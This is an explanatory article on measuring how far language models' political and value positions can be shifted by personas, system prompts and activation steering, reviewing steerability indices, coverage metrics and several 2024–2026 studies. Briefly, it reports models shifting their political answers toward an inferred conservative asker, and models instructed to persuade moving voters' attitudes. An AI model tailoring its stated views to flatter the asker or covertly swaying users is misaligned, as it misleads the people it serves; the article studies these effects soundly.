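# How far language models can be moved along value and ideology axes

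## What does it mean to map how far a model can be moved?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model will usually answer when asked whether it agrees with a political statement. Since at least 2023, researchers have given models questionnaires written for people and used the answers to place the models on political scales. Most of these studies report one position per model. In a smaller and newer group of studies, researchers examine how far instructions or further training can shift that position, and where the movement stops.

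### From one answer to a region

Suppose a researcher asks a model to respond to the statement that governments should tax large fortunes more heavily, using one of five labels from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). With nothing political in the prompt, the model picks "agree" (+1). The researcher then adds a paragraph telling the model that it believes in free markets and regards taxation as theft, and the model picks "strongly disagree" (−2). The answer has moved three steps, the most it could move in that direction. A socialist paragraph could have moved it at most one step, to "strongly agree". *Headroom* is the distance between the starting answer and an end of the scale, and it limits how far any instruction can move the model in that direction.

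A questionnaire uses dozens of statements because a single one is weak evidence. Most statements count toward at least one *axis*, a scale between two opposed *poles*, such as economic left and economic right. The weighted answers add up to a position on each axis. The *default position*, or baseline, is the model's position when nothing in the prompt is meant to move it. A *steered position* is the same model's position under a particular instruction, and the *displacement* is the distance between the two. A model's word choice is usually partly random, so careful studies run the whole questionnaire several times and average the results.

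*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) mapped seven commercial models this way. Each model answered 70 statements ten times under each of thirteen conditions (a baseline and twelve ideological descriptions), for a total of 63,700 answers across the seven models. Averaging the answers gives each model thirteen points, one per condition. Plotted on two axes, these points are a first approximation of the model's *reachable region*, which is the set of all positions that a stated set of interventions can move it to on a stated questionnaire. *Coverage* is the share of the two-axis square that the steered points span. Some studies instead use a steerability index for each direction, which is the distance the model moves toward a pole divided by the full distance between the poles.

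Mapping how far a model can be moved drops the assumption that the model has a single political position. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, write that each model has a "family of conditional response distributions", which vary with the role, the instructions and the technical settings. Most audits measure the default, which is one member of that family.

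### Ways of moving a model

Bućan and colleagues steered model behavior through the *system prompt*, the text an operator puts before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. For example, a company that builds a tutoring service on someone else's model writes its rules there, and its users often cannot see them.

The researchers wrote a *persona* into the system prompt, a description of a person or worldview for the model to adopt. Personas vary considerably in how political they are. Those in this audit are 70 to 250 words long, address the model as "you", and state convictions explicitly, in three strengths from moderate to hardline. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) first used 200,000 short synthetic profiles of people's roles, backgrounds and interests, and added explicit ideological cues only in a second experiment.

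Unlike a prompt, *fine-tuning* changes the model itself. It continues the training on chosen examples, such as texts from one political camp, and so changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The change stays in place for every later conversation. *Activation steering* leaves the weights alone and instead changes the long lists of internal numbers that the model computes from text as it runs. A researcher looks for a direction in those numbers that separates, say, left-wing from right-wing answers, and adds some amount of it while the model works. Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used a simple version of this to move models' answers to a political questionnaire in several languages. Because the method needs access to the model's internals, researchers outside the big companies can try it only on models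 with public weights.

### The two questionnaires

An *instrument* is a fixed set of questions with scoring rules that turn the answers into a position. Most maps use either the Political Compass Test, a quiz that has been online since 2001, or a newer 70-item questionnaire in the style of 8values, a similar public quiz with more axes.

| | Political Compass Test | 8values-style questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
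| Statements | 62 | 70 |
| Answer options | four, with no neutral option | five, including neutral |
| Axes | economic (left to right); social (libertarian to authoritarian) | economic (left to market); diplomatic (world to nation); government (liberty to authority); society (progress to tradition) |
| Scale | −10 to +10; negative means left or libertarian | 0 to 100; high means left, world, liberty or progress |

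The Political Compass and 8values scales run in opposite directions, so charts are easy to misread. A strongly left-wing model scores near −10 on the Compass and near 100 on 8values. The Compass also has a single social axis, while 8values has one for the power of the state and another for attachment to tradition. A persona that praises both order and tradition will therefore show up on one Compass axis and two 8values axes.

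A score in the exact middle of the 8values scale is ambiguous, because a model can get it by answering "neutral" to everything or by giving strong agreements and strong disagreements that cancel out. The Compass has no neutral option, but a score near its centre is also ambiguous because random guessing averages out there, as Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the digital spectrum*.

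Researchers can also collect answers to the same statements in different ways. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had each model write a short essay on each of the 62 Compass propositions instead of choosing a fixed answer. A second model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rated how far each essay agreed with the proposition. A position based on rated essays may not mean the same thing as one based on forced choices, even if the coordinates are the same.

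### Why every map is a lower bound

A map therefore describes how far a particular model moved on a particular instrument, under the interventions somebody tried, on a given date. The date matters because the model behind a commercial service can change. Bućan and colleagues collected their main data through such services between 19 and 21 May 2026, and they call the result a dated snapshot for that reason.

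A map gives only a lower bound on how far a model can be moved, because it depends on the interventions tried. A persona that brings a model to some position shows that at least that version of the model can reach it. If none of the personas reaches a position, a different wording, a longer prompt, or one that includes sample answers might still succeed. Bućan and colleagues write that the region their twelve personas traced reflects the prompts they used and does not exhaust what the models can reach. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, who gave each model eight extreme personas spaced around the Compass, concede that more prompts might have produced more precise boundaries.

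Coverage areas are weaker evidence than the measured points, because researchers calculate an area by joining the outermost points and counting everything inside. In a follow-up experiment, Bućan and colleagues joined four points per model. They note that straight lines between four points miss any place where the true boundary bulges outward, which makes the area too small. But counting the whole interior also assumes that some prompt would move the model to each position in it, which four prompts cannot show. A model might jump from one persona's answers to another's with little in between.

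### Where models start

Default positions vary much less than one might expect, given that companies in several countries train the models on different data. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Compass and two other political questionnaires, ten times each. They described the task in the prompt as a standardized survey for academic research and allowed only an answer code, with no explanation. On the Compass, 25 of the 26 models (96.2%, though the abstract says 96.3%) fell in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was just outside it, at −1.4 on the economic axis and +0.6 on the social one. Adding seven more models lowers the share to 93.9%, because one of the seven falls in the libertarian-right quadrant.

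The models fall in different parts of the quadrant, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages −6.5 and −7.8, toward the corner. Grok 4 is also clearly libertarian, at −5.8, but nearly central on economics, at −0.4. Rewording the instructions for a separate group of seven models barely changed their scores, and differences between models accounted for over 90% of the variation.

The leftward lean also appears in earlier audits and on other tests. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) lists two audits from 2023 that placed GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, at around (−4, −4) and (−3, −5). *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play scenarios instead of a questionnaire and still found seven of eight models left of centre. Grok was again the exception, averaging slightly right of centre, though the difference was not statistically significant.

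Still, a model's default position is always measured under some prompt. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on three instruments when the asker was unspecified, and that their answers shifted rightward when the asker was a conservative Republican. A questionnaire presented as academic research may also hint at who is asking. Such hints would not make the libertarian-left cluster an illusion, but each study has to define what it counts as "no instruction".

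A model's default position reveals little about how far it can be moved. In Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's results, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash have similar defaults, at −4.6 and −5.1 respectively on both axes. Under the same eight extreme personas, Llama 3's positions spanned 14.8% of the Compass and Gemini 2.0 Flash's spanned 67.5%. Two Claude models show a starker contrast, with identical listed defaults and coverage of 0.3% and 51.4%, but this pair deserves less trust because it is odd for two models to match to the decimal on both axes.

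A model's default score records what it does without pressure, not how it responds to pressure. A model may refuse to write in an extreme voice, or do it so badly that the essay still reads as its usual view. Two models can also get the same total from very different answers. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, Qwen3.6 Max Preview answered "neutral" to 81.6% of the statements at baseline and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to only 6.4%. They found that this rate had little to do with a model's position on the compass. A model that starts out mostly neutral can move a long way just by starting to take positions, while one with firm answers has to reverse them.

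### Why people want to know the range

The question of how far a model can be moved grew partly out of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared models' answers with American opinion surveys. According to a summary by Bućan and colleagues, models trained on human ratings of their answers matched the views of liberal, well-educated and high-income groups more closely than those of others, and prompts that asked for another demographic group's view did surprisingly little to correct the mismatch. The survey benchmark from that work is still widely used, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The finding itself is dated, because it concerns models from 2023 or earlier and a weaker kind of instruction. When a prompt only names a social group, the model has to infer what the group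 thinks, while later ideological personas state the opinions outright. The test was also harder, since it required matching the spread of a whole group's answers rather than moving an average to the left or right.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose a goal they call *steerable pluralism*. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a given set of perspectives if it answers faithfully from whichever one the prompt specifies. They argue that a model that can't be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it, so on this account a narrow range is a defect. They don't call for an unlimited range, since someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and they would consider excluding hate speech. They also warn that a broad label can reduce a group to a stereotype. Faithfulness is a stricter test than movement,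 because a model that has moved far enough to give conservative answers to 62 statements may still express a conservatism that few conservatives would recognise.

Others ask who decides where in this range a model sits. If a system prompt can place a model anywhere on a political axis, whoever writes the prompt makes that decision. Bućan and colleagues describe users encountering a political default that a platform chose and that they can neither see nor contest, or one that software derived from their past conversations without anyone choosing it. Aldahoul and colleagues provide some evidence that steering a model can affect its users as well as its questionnaire answers. In their preregistered experiment, American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers had told the model to argue one side, attitudes moved by more than 10 percentage points relative to conversations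 with an unsteered model, which had no detectable effect. But the researchers explicitly told the steered models to persuade, so the experiment does not show how much a model would sway users if its persona held a view without setting out to argue for it.

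## How is a steerability index computed from baseline and steered answers?

A steerability index expresses the difference between a model's answers with and without steering as a single number. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), from IBM Research, develops one and applies it to six models. It covers 32 traits, ranging from agreeableness to utilitarianism, and only two have a political label. The calculation would work the same way on any axis where each answer counts toward one pole or the other.

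### From statements to a profile

The statements come from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. For each trait, it has 500 short statements that express the trait and 500 that express its opposite. Under agreeableness, "It is important to be kind" is labeled positive and "I am cold and aloof" is labeled negative. Each statement has a label confidence between 0.5 and 1, which is another model's estimate of the probability that the label is correct.

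Miehling and colleagues kept only the traits that had at least 300 statements in each direction with a confidence of 0.85 or more. That left 70 of the original 133, which they cut to 32 to save computing time. For each trait and direction, they set aside 100 statements for steering and 200 for *profiling*, their word for measuring where the model stands on the trait. Because the two sets are separate, a model cannot score well just by recognising a sentence from its prompt.

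To steer a model, the researchers put the line "You abide by the following principles" in the system prompt, followed by *k* statements drawn at random from the steering set. They then ask the model whether it would make a given profiling statement. In one example, the principles are about being organized and thorough, and the profiling statement describes a haphazard approach to tasks, so answering "no" counts toward conscientiousness. For the baseline, they ask the same kind of question with no principles in the prompt.

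The profiling questions mix positive and negative statements because some models tend to say yes whatever the question. With an even mix, a model that always says yes scores in the middle of the scale. A middle score can therefore reflect either mixed views or a habit of agreeing, as it can on the 8values questionnaire.

The software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word and records the more probable word, so the model does not have to write out its answer. The researchers also tried asking for written answers in a fixed format, but many models followed the format much less reliably once the prompt contained steering statements. Comparing probabilities avoids that problem, but recording only the more probable word discards how strongly the model prefers it. A prompt that moves a model from near certainty to a slight preference for "yes" counts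 as no change, while a tiny shift across the halfway point counts as a full reversal.

Each recorded answer then updates a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is for the unknown proportion of answers that a model gives in the positive direction. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape and work like running tallies of evidence for and against the trait. The curve's mean is α / (α + β), and the curve narrows as the tallies grow.

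Saying yes to a positive statement or no to a negative one adds to α, and the opposite answers add to β. The amount added is 2 × (*c* − 0.5), where *c* is the label confidence, so an answer adds nothing if the confidence is 0.5. "I am cold and aloof" has a confidence of 0.976, so an answer to it adds 0.95. Because of the 0.85 confidence cut-off, every answer adds at least 0.70, so the weighting makes only a modest difference.

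The resulting curve is the model's *profile* on that trait. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the baseline profile for agreeableness has a mean of 0.978 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Its baseline profile for risk-seeking has a mean of 0.477 and a standard deviation of 0.073.

### From profiles to an index

The poles are also profiles. The positive pole is the curve that would result if every answer went in the positive direction, and the negative pole is the equivalent curve for the negative direction. Both depend only on the questions and the scoring rule, so they stay fixed even if no prompt moves a model to either one.

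The researchers measure how far a profile is from a pole using the *Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance. If each curve is a pile of earth spread along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distance to compare models' survey answers with people's because it takes the order of the answers into account. Shifting answers from "strongly agree" to "agree" gives a smaller distance than shifting them to "strongly disagree", whereas some other common measures count every mismatch equally.

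The distance from the baseline profile to a pole is the headroom in that direction, which Miehling and colleagues call steering capacity. The index is the amount by which steering shortens that distance, divided by the distance between the two poles:

γ⁺ = [W(baseline, positive pole) − W(profile steered up, positive pole)] / W(positive pole, negative pole)

γ⁻ = [W(baseline, negative pole) − W(profile steered down, negative pole)] / W(positive pole, negative pole)

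W is the Wasserstein distance. "Up" means toward the named trait and "down" means away from it. Each steering budget *k* has its own up and down values.

The index can be negative because steering can backfire. If a model told to be more agreeable ends up less so, the steered profile is farther from the positive pole than the baseline was, and γ⁺ is negative. The formulas give a positive index for successful steering in either direction, but the paper's results table prints values for the negative direction with a minus sign. An entry of −0.56 there means the model moved 0.56 of the scale toward the negative pole, as intended.

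### A worked example

Suppose a model has a baseline mean of 0.80 on some trait. Steering up raises it to 0.92, and steering down lowers it to 0.30. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the poles are single points at 0 and 1.

| | Steering up | Steering down |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom before steering | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Distance to the pole after steering | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Steerability index | 0.12 | 0.50 |
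| Share of headroom used | 60% | 62.5% |

By the index, this model is about four times as steerable downward as upward, but it also had four times as much headroom downward. It covered about three fifths of the headroom in each direction, so by that measure it is almost equally steerable both ways.

The index depends on the baseline because its denominator is the length of the whole scale. If each pole is treated as a single point, a model that moves from 0.80 to 0.92 has an upward index of (1 − 0.80) − (1 − 0.92), which simplifies to 0.92 − 0.80, the distance the model moved. The paper gives the possible range of the index as −1 to 1, but a model that starts at 0.80 cannot score above 0.20 going up.

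The effect grows quickly toward the ends of the scale. Here is the index for three imaginary models that each use exactly 60% of their headroom in both directions:

| Baseline | Index up | Index down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

Miehling and colleagues write that their indices account for each model's baseline and so allow a uniform comparison across models and traits. The indices do measure change from the baseline instead of the final position, but they do not remove the effect of starting near a pole.

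Dividing by headroom also has problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a baseline of 0.990 on the trait "politically liberal", with a standard deviation of 0.014. The headroom above that baseline is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, so any share calculated from it would be mostly noise. Steering also need not use equal shares of headroom in both directions. Statisticians often compare proportions by their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no, which stretches the scale near its ends. In the worked example, the model appears four times as steerable downward as upward by raw change, about twice as steerable by log-odds, and equally steerable by share of headroom.

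The paper does not state which order of the Wasserstein distance it uses, but the choice matters little. Higher orders penalise long moves more heavily. When the pole is a single point, the first-order distance is the gap between the profile's mean and the pole, as in the example. The second-order distance is the square root of the average squared distance to the pole, so it also depends on the width of the curve. With widths typical of the paper's baseline tables, the second-order indices in the example would be 0.119 and 0.494 instead of 0.12 and 0.50.

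### What the six models did

The six models are Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Granite-7B and Granite-13B from IBM, and Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium from Microsoft. All are small models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

With a single steering statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average steerability index of 0.22 in the positive direction and −0.56 in the negative. Granite-7B averaged 0.05 and −0.16. Llama's average was thus about 4.4 times Granite's in the positive direction and 3.5 times in the negative, although the two models are similar in size. The researchers report that more sophisticated models tended to be more steerable, and suggest a link to how well a model learns from examples in its prompt.

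The steering and profiling statements for a trait are worded differently but are close in meaning. In one of the paper's sample prompts, the model reads a principle about accepting other people's ideas and then has to say whether it often starts arguments. It only has to recognise that the two conflict. This is much easier than working out what a free-market conservative would think about 62 unrelated propositions, so a high index here does not imply that the model can be steered across a wide range on a political questionnaire.

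The results also differed between politics, ethics, personality and risk. Some of those differences existed before steering, because the models' baselines vary widely from trait to trait. The table below gives the lowest and highest baselines among the six models for six of the traits, and the largest upward index those baselines would allow with the poles at 0 and 1.

| Trait | Baselines of the six models | Largest possible index toward the trait |
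|---|---|---|
| Politically liberal | 0.92–0.99 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Politically conservative | 0.50–0.67 | 0.33–0.50 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.83–0.97 | 0.03–0.17 |
| Moral nihilism | 0.19–0.41 | 0.59–0.81 |
| Agreeableness | 0.86–0.99 | 0.01–0.14 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.39–0.58 | 0.42–0.61 |

No prompt could have produced a large upward index for liberalism or agreeableness, because the models already start near the top of those scales. They start near the middle on risk-seeking, so a difference between the upward and downward indices there would be much better evidence that the models are harder to steer in one direction.

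The baselines show that the two political traits are not opposite ends of one axis. If they were, each model's two scores would add up to about 1, but they add up to between 1.43 and 1.63. The models give liberal answers to nearly everything on the liberal scale and roughly split their answers on the conservative one. A model that moves away from "politically liberal" has started rejecting liberal statements or accepting their opposites, but this does not show that it would now accept the statements on the conservative scale.

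### Reading a steerability curve

A *steerability curve* plots the index against the number of steering statements, with one line for each direction, to show how much each extra statement adds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 thesis on activation steering, summarizes a similar curve by the slope of a straight line fitted to it.

 
The thesis uses that slope to rank behaviors by how easily they can be steered.

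Some of the IBM group's curves flatten after a few statements, and some reverse, so that adding statements reduces the effect. A curve can flatten for at least two reasons. The model may have reached the end of the scale, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost has on the liberal scale before any steering. Or it may have stopped well short of the end because more statements of the same kind no longer help. Only the second is saturation that reveals something about the model, and telling the two apart requires the baseline as well as the curve.

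A plateau shows the limit of one kind of prompt. The steering statements for a trait repeat much the same idea, so the tenth probably adds little to the first nine. Small dips may be due to chance, because the researchers draw both the steering statements and the questions at random.

### Does the asymmetry survive a correction for headroom?

Miehling and colleagues conclude that many models have limited steerability because their baselines are skewed and because, on many traits, they are easier to steer in one direction than the other. They describe the second effect as a resistance that can exist even when a model has room to move. The averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct seem to show this resistance clearly, at 0.22 for steering up and 0.56 for steering down.

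The paper does not report what share of the available distance one statement covered, but this can be roughly estimated by dividing the published average indices by the average headroom. The headroom comes from the paper's appendix, which lists every model's baseline on all 32 traits. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average baseline of 0.75, which leaves an average headroom of 0.25 going up and 0.75 going down. It starts above 0.95 on 12 of the 32 traits. Granite-7B has an average baseline of 0.68.

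| | Index up | Index down | Share of headroom up | Share of headroom down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.56 | 88% | 75% |
| Granite-7B | 0.05 | 0.16 | 15% | 24% |

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the asymmetry reverses slightly. Its upward index was already close to the highest value its baselines allowed. For Granite-7B, the ratio between the two directions falls from about three to about one and a half. Most of the apparent difference in these averages therefore comes from the models' baselines.

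The check is approximate because it assumes that the published averages weight all 32 traits equally and that the poles are at exactly 0 and 1. The highest baselines in the appendix stop at 0.990, which suggests that the poles lie slightly inside that range, but this would change the shares by no more than about two percentage points. More importantly, averages can hide opposite patterns on individual traits. One trait may be much harder to steer upward and another much harder to steer downward, and the two asymmetries could cancel out in the average. The check therefore undermines the averages as evidence for a general asymmetry, but particular traits could still be asymmetric.

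The average also depends on how the traits are named. "Up" means more agreeable on one trait and more psychopathic on another. Renaming "risk-averse" as "risk-tolerant" and reversing its labels would swap its upward and downward scores without changing the model. An average across these traits therefore cannot show that models resist being moved toward anything in particular. The political axes are easier to interpret because left and right keep their meaning from one statement to the next.

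### Measuring the miss instead of the movement

An index of movement gives a model a higher score for getting closer to a pole. But users often want a specific position between the poles, with everything else unchanged. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) covers that case by treating each request as a point in a space with several dimensions and measuring how far the model's output lands from it.

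Their task is rewriting text, and their four dimensions are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas score each dimension, and the researchers rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The original text, the requested version and the model's rewrite are each a point in this four-dimensional space. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between the requested point and the rewrite's point, so lower is better.

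The error has two components, miscalibration and orthogonality. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction divided by the distance requested, and it covers both overshooting and undershooting. *Orthogonality* measures side effects as the sideways part of the movement divided by the total distance moved. It is 0 when the model moves only along the requested line and 1 when all of its movement is sideways.

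An invented political example shows what these measures add to a steerability index. Both axes of a map run from 0 to 1, where 1 means economic right on the first and authoritarian on the second. A model starts at (0.3, 0.3). The prompt asks for a more market-friendly position with no change on social questions, so the target is (0.7, 0.3), but the model ends up at (0.6, 0.6). A steerability index on the economic axis would be 0.30, a respectable result. The steering error is 0.32, and only a small part of it comes from stopping short on economics. Miscalibration is 0.25, while orthogonality is 0.71 because the model moved as far toward the authoritarian end as toward the market.

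The IBM index cannot detect such a shift because each statement in its dataset is labeled for only one trait. Miehling and colleagues define a model's profile as a joint distribution over all traits, but they acknowledge that their data reduce it to a separate distribution for each trait. They also profile each model on the same trait they steer. If a prompt that made a model more risk-seeking also made it less agreeable, the benchmark would not record the drop in agreeableness.

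An index of movement also fails to detect overshooting. If a prompt asks for a moderately conservative voice and the model answers like a hardliner, its index goes up. Chang and colleagues propose a measure that counts the extra movement as error.

Side effects were large in their experiments. The main test paired each of 64 source texts with 32 requests, for 2,048 in total, and each request involved three of the four dimensions. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of the models when each had a single attempt, which corresponds to roughly as much movement sideways as in the requested direction. Larger models were better at moving the right distance, but size had little effect on orthogonality.

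Part of the problem is that some attributes tend to move together. When asked for a harder text with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal as well. The median error was 0.404 for requests that went with this tendency and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as harder but less formal. These experiments concern style, not opinions, so they don't show whether political axes are linked in the same way.

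The experiments also show that a model can reach positions it seldom produces. When the researchers sampled four rewrites from the small Llama-3.1-8B and kept the one closest to the request, the median error fell to 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4.1. Keeping the best of up to 128 attempts reduced the error further, though slowly. An index built from average answers can therefore understate how far some of a model's individual answers go.

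Either part of the error can mislead when read alone. In a simpler test with two dimensions, Llama-3.1-8B copied the source text unchanged in 135 of 1,024 cases. A copy has no side effects, so it scores well on orthogonality even though the model ignored the request. The failure shows up in miscalibration, because none of the requested movement took place.

Applying the measure to political steering would require an agreed point on the scale that corresponds to the request, which exists for text length and reading difficulty but not for ideology. A formula can determine whether a text is much longer than the original, but to score a "moderate conservative" persona, a researcher would first have to decide where on the Compass a moderate conservative belongs. Part of the resulting error would come from that decision.

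## How far do models move when the prompt names no ideology?

Everyday prompts usually contain weaker hints than steering statements and ideological personas, which tell a model what to believe. An operator may tell a model to act as a farmer or a film critic, and a user may mention a job, an age or a grievance. These details can change a model's political answers even though nobody has asked it to take a side. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of early research, noted that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could predict a person's votes and survey answers from a description of their background.

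### A test with 200,000 personas

Bernardelle and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They gave 200,000 personas to each of seven models with public weights. The personas come from PersonaHub, a public collection of synthetic descriptions, most about a sentence long. One describes a farmer who supplies a fast-food franchise, and another describes a historian from Ankara who studies Turkish journalism. Four of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three have 70 or 72 billion. All seven came out between October 2023 and January 2025, so none is current.

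Each model answered all 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as each persona. The prompt contained the statement, the four answer options and an instruction to respond from the persona's perspective. The software blocked any output other than the four options and always took the model's most probable answer. This makes the results easy to compare, but models could not refuse, so even a model that would normally decline to speak for some persona received a position on the map.

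One pass through the personas produces 12.4 million answers per model, or 86.8 million for all seven. The researchers made two more passes with an explicit political label added to every persona, which brings the total to about 260 million.

### What coverage counts

To calculate coverage, the researchers divide the Compass into a fixed grid of cells and count the cells where at least one persona lands:

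coverage = occupied cells / all cells

The paper does not give the number of cells, but all seven published percentages are consistent with a grid of 1,068, which would make each cell about 0.09 percentage points.

A few outlying personas can therefore inflate coverage considerably. Llama-3.1-70B has the highest coverage, at 49.06%, or 524 occupied cells. Its coverage would be the same if 523 personas, about 0.26% of the total, each landed in a cell of their own and the other 199,477 all landed in a single cell. Even 100 outliers, each in an otherwise empty cell, would add more than nine percentage points. The formula sets no minimum number of personas per cell, and the paper reports no version that leaves out thinly populated cells.

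Coverage also depends on how many personas the researchers try, because each extra persona can fill a new cell and none can lower the total. The percentages can't be compared with those of Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, which measure the whole area inside the outermost positions. Counting cells excludes positions that no prompt reached, but it gives a cell with one persona the same weight as a cell with 50,000.

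The study's other measure, *dispersion*, is the average distance, in Compass points, between a persona's position and the average position of all personas. It is less sensitive to outliers because every persona has equal weight, so a few hundred unusual ones barely change it.

| Model | Dispersion | Coverage | Authoritarian left | Authoritarian right | Libertarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
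| Mistral-7B | 1.57 | 26.3% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 31.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 35.1% | 11.8% | 23.9% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 14.0% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 12.9% | 29.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 1.23 | 17.2% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.45 | 49.1% | 38.4% | 49.8% | 42.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.38 | 46.4% | 34.1% | 48.2% | 38.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.28 | 36.7% | 20.8% | 33.3% | 32.2% | 55.7% |

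The last four columns give the share of each quadrant's cells that at least one persona reached.

### Where the personas land

In every model, most personas land in the libertarian-left quadrant, where nearly all models also sit by default. Personas typically land close together, with a dispersion of 0.8 to 1.6 points on a map whose axes are each 20 points long. Swapping one ordinary biography for another therefore changes a model's position little, although rare biographies move the larger models into every quadrant.

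Llama-3.1-70B covers 14 percentage points more of the map than Llama-3.1-8B, yet its dispersion is slightly lower. This suggests that the additional cells come from a few personas far from the rest. Most of those cells are in the authoritarian half of the map. Coverage of the authoritarian left rises from 11.8% to 38.4%, while coverage of the libertarian right stays about the same.

A check on 20,000 personas gives this reading some support. The researchers changed the order of the answer options and calculated the excess kurtosis of the positions, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is 0 for a bell curve. On the economic axis, it averaged 6.9 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the 70B average fell to 0.1 when they reworded the instruction instead, so the heavy tails depend partly on the prompt's wording.

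The study provides less information about displacement, the distance from a model's default position. Bernardelle and colleagues also tested each model without a persona, and their charts mark both this default and the persona average, but they do not report the distance between the two. Dispersion does not measure displacement because it is calculated from the persona average. If every persona moved a model three points to the right of its default, dispersion would be the same as if none did.

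The main pattern does not seem to depend on PersonaHub. The researchers repeated the test with 20,000 personas from another synthetic collection, Nemotron-Personas-USA, and compared the results with those from 20,000 PersonaHub personas, using equal numbers because more personas can fill more cells. Positions again clustered in the libertarian left and spread more widely in the larger models, though their exact distribution differed. The comparison is visual, with no coverage figures for the new personas. A trial of GPT-5.1 with 100 personas also produced some spread, but it is too small to indicate that model's range.

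### Do seven models support a claim about size?

All three large models have higher coverage than any of the four small ones. If size made no difference and the seven models were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 35. But the models are not independent, because two of the large ones are successive Llama releases of the same size, and Zephyr is a further-trained version of an earlier Mistral-7B.

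The best evidence on model size comes from comparing models within a family. Coverage rises from 35.1% in the smaller Llama-3.1 model to 49.1% in the larger, and from 14.0% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5. With only two pairs, though, the larger model would come out ahead in both one time in four by chance, even if size had no effect. Family also matters a great deal, since Llama-3.1-8B has almost the same coverage as Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times its size.

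Differences other than size could explain the pattern, because developers may train their large and small models differently after the initial training, as Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge. The study has no model between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether coverage rises steadily with size. The result also depends on the measure, since dispersion rises with size in the Qwen pair but not in the Llama pair. Small models can be very sensitive to wording, too. Rewording the instruction moved Mistral-7B's average position by 1.57 points, as much as its dispersion.

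Among these seven models, the larger ones reached more of the map when given the same personas. This result does not establish a general scaling law, and Bernardelle and colleagues do not infer one from their experiments. Earlier work points the same way. *Language Model Behavior* cites a finding that larger models more often repeat political views from the prompt, though repeating a stated view is easier than inferring one from a biography.

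### Which personas move a model in which direction

To see whether a persona's background shifts models in a particular direction, the researchers used software to group the personas into 15 themes by similarity of meaning, then compared where each theme's personas landed with where the whole set did. History personas landed more often on the economic left, and business personas on the economic right. Personas with a political theme landed unusually often in both the authoritarian right and the libertarian left. These patterns were broadly the same in the Llama and Qwen models, and were stronger in the larger ones.

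The differences between themes come mainly from a limited set of statements, most of them economic. History personas agreed more often that corporations need environmental regulation and that land should not be a commodity. Business personas agreed less with the statement about land and more with the statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support.

To map these differences, the researchers subtract the expected number of personas in each grid cell from the number they found, then divide by the variation expected from chance. The result grows with the number of personas in a theme, so with more than 22,000 history personas, even a modest excess in a cell can stand out strongly. The maps therefore do not show how many points a theme moves a model.

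Some of the personas name an ideology, such as a socialist historian from Oxford and a student interested in anarcho-syndicalism. The political theme has 22,161 personas and produced the most distant positions. Because one persona is enough to fill a cell, openly political descriptions could account for much of the published coverage. Recalculating coverage without them would give a better estimate of the effect of background alone, but the study does not include that calculation.

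### Worked answers in the user's message

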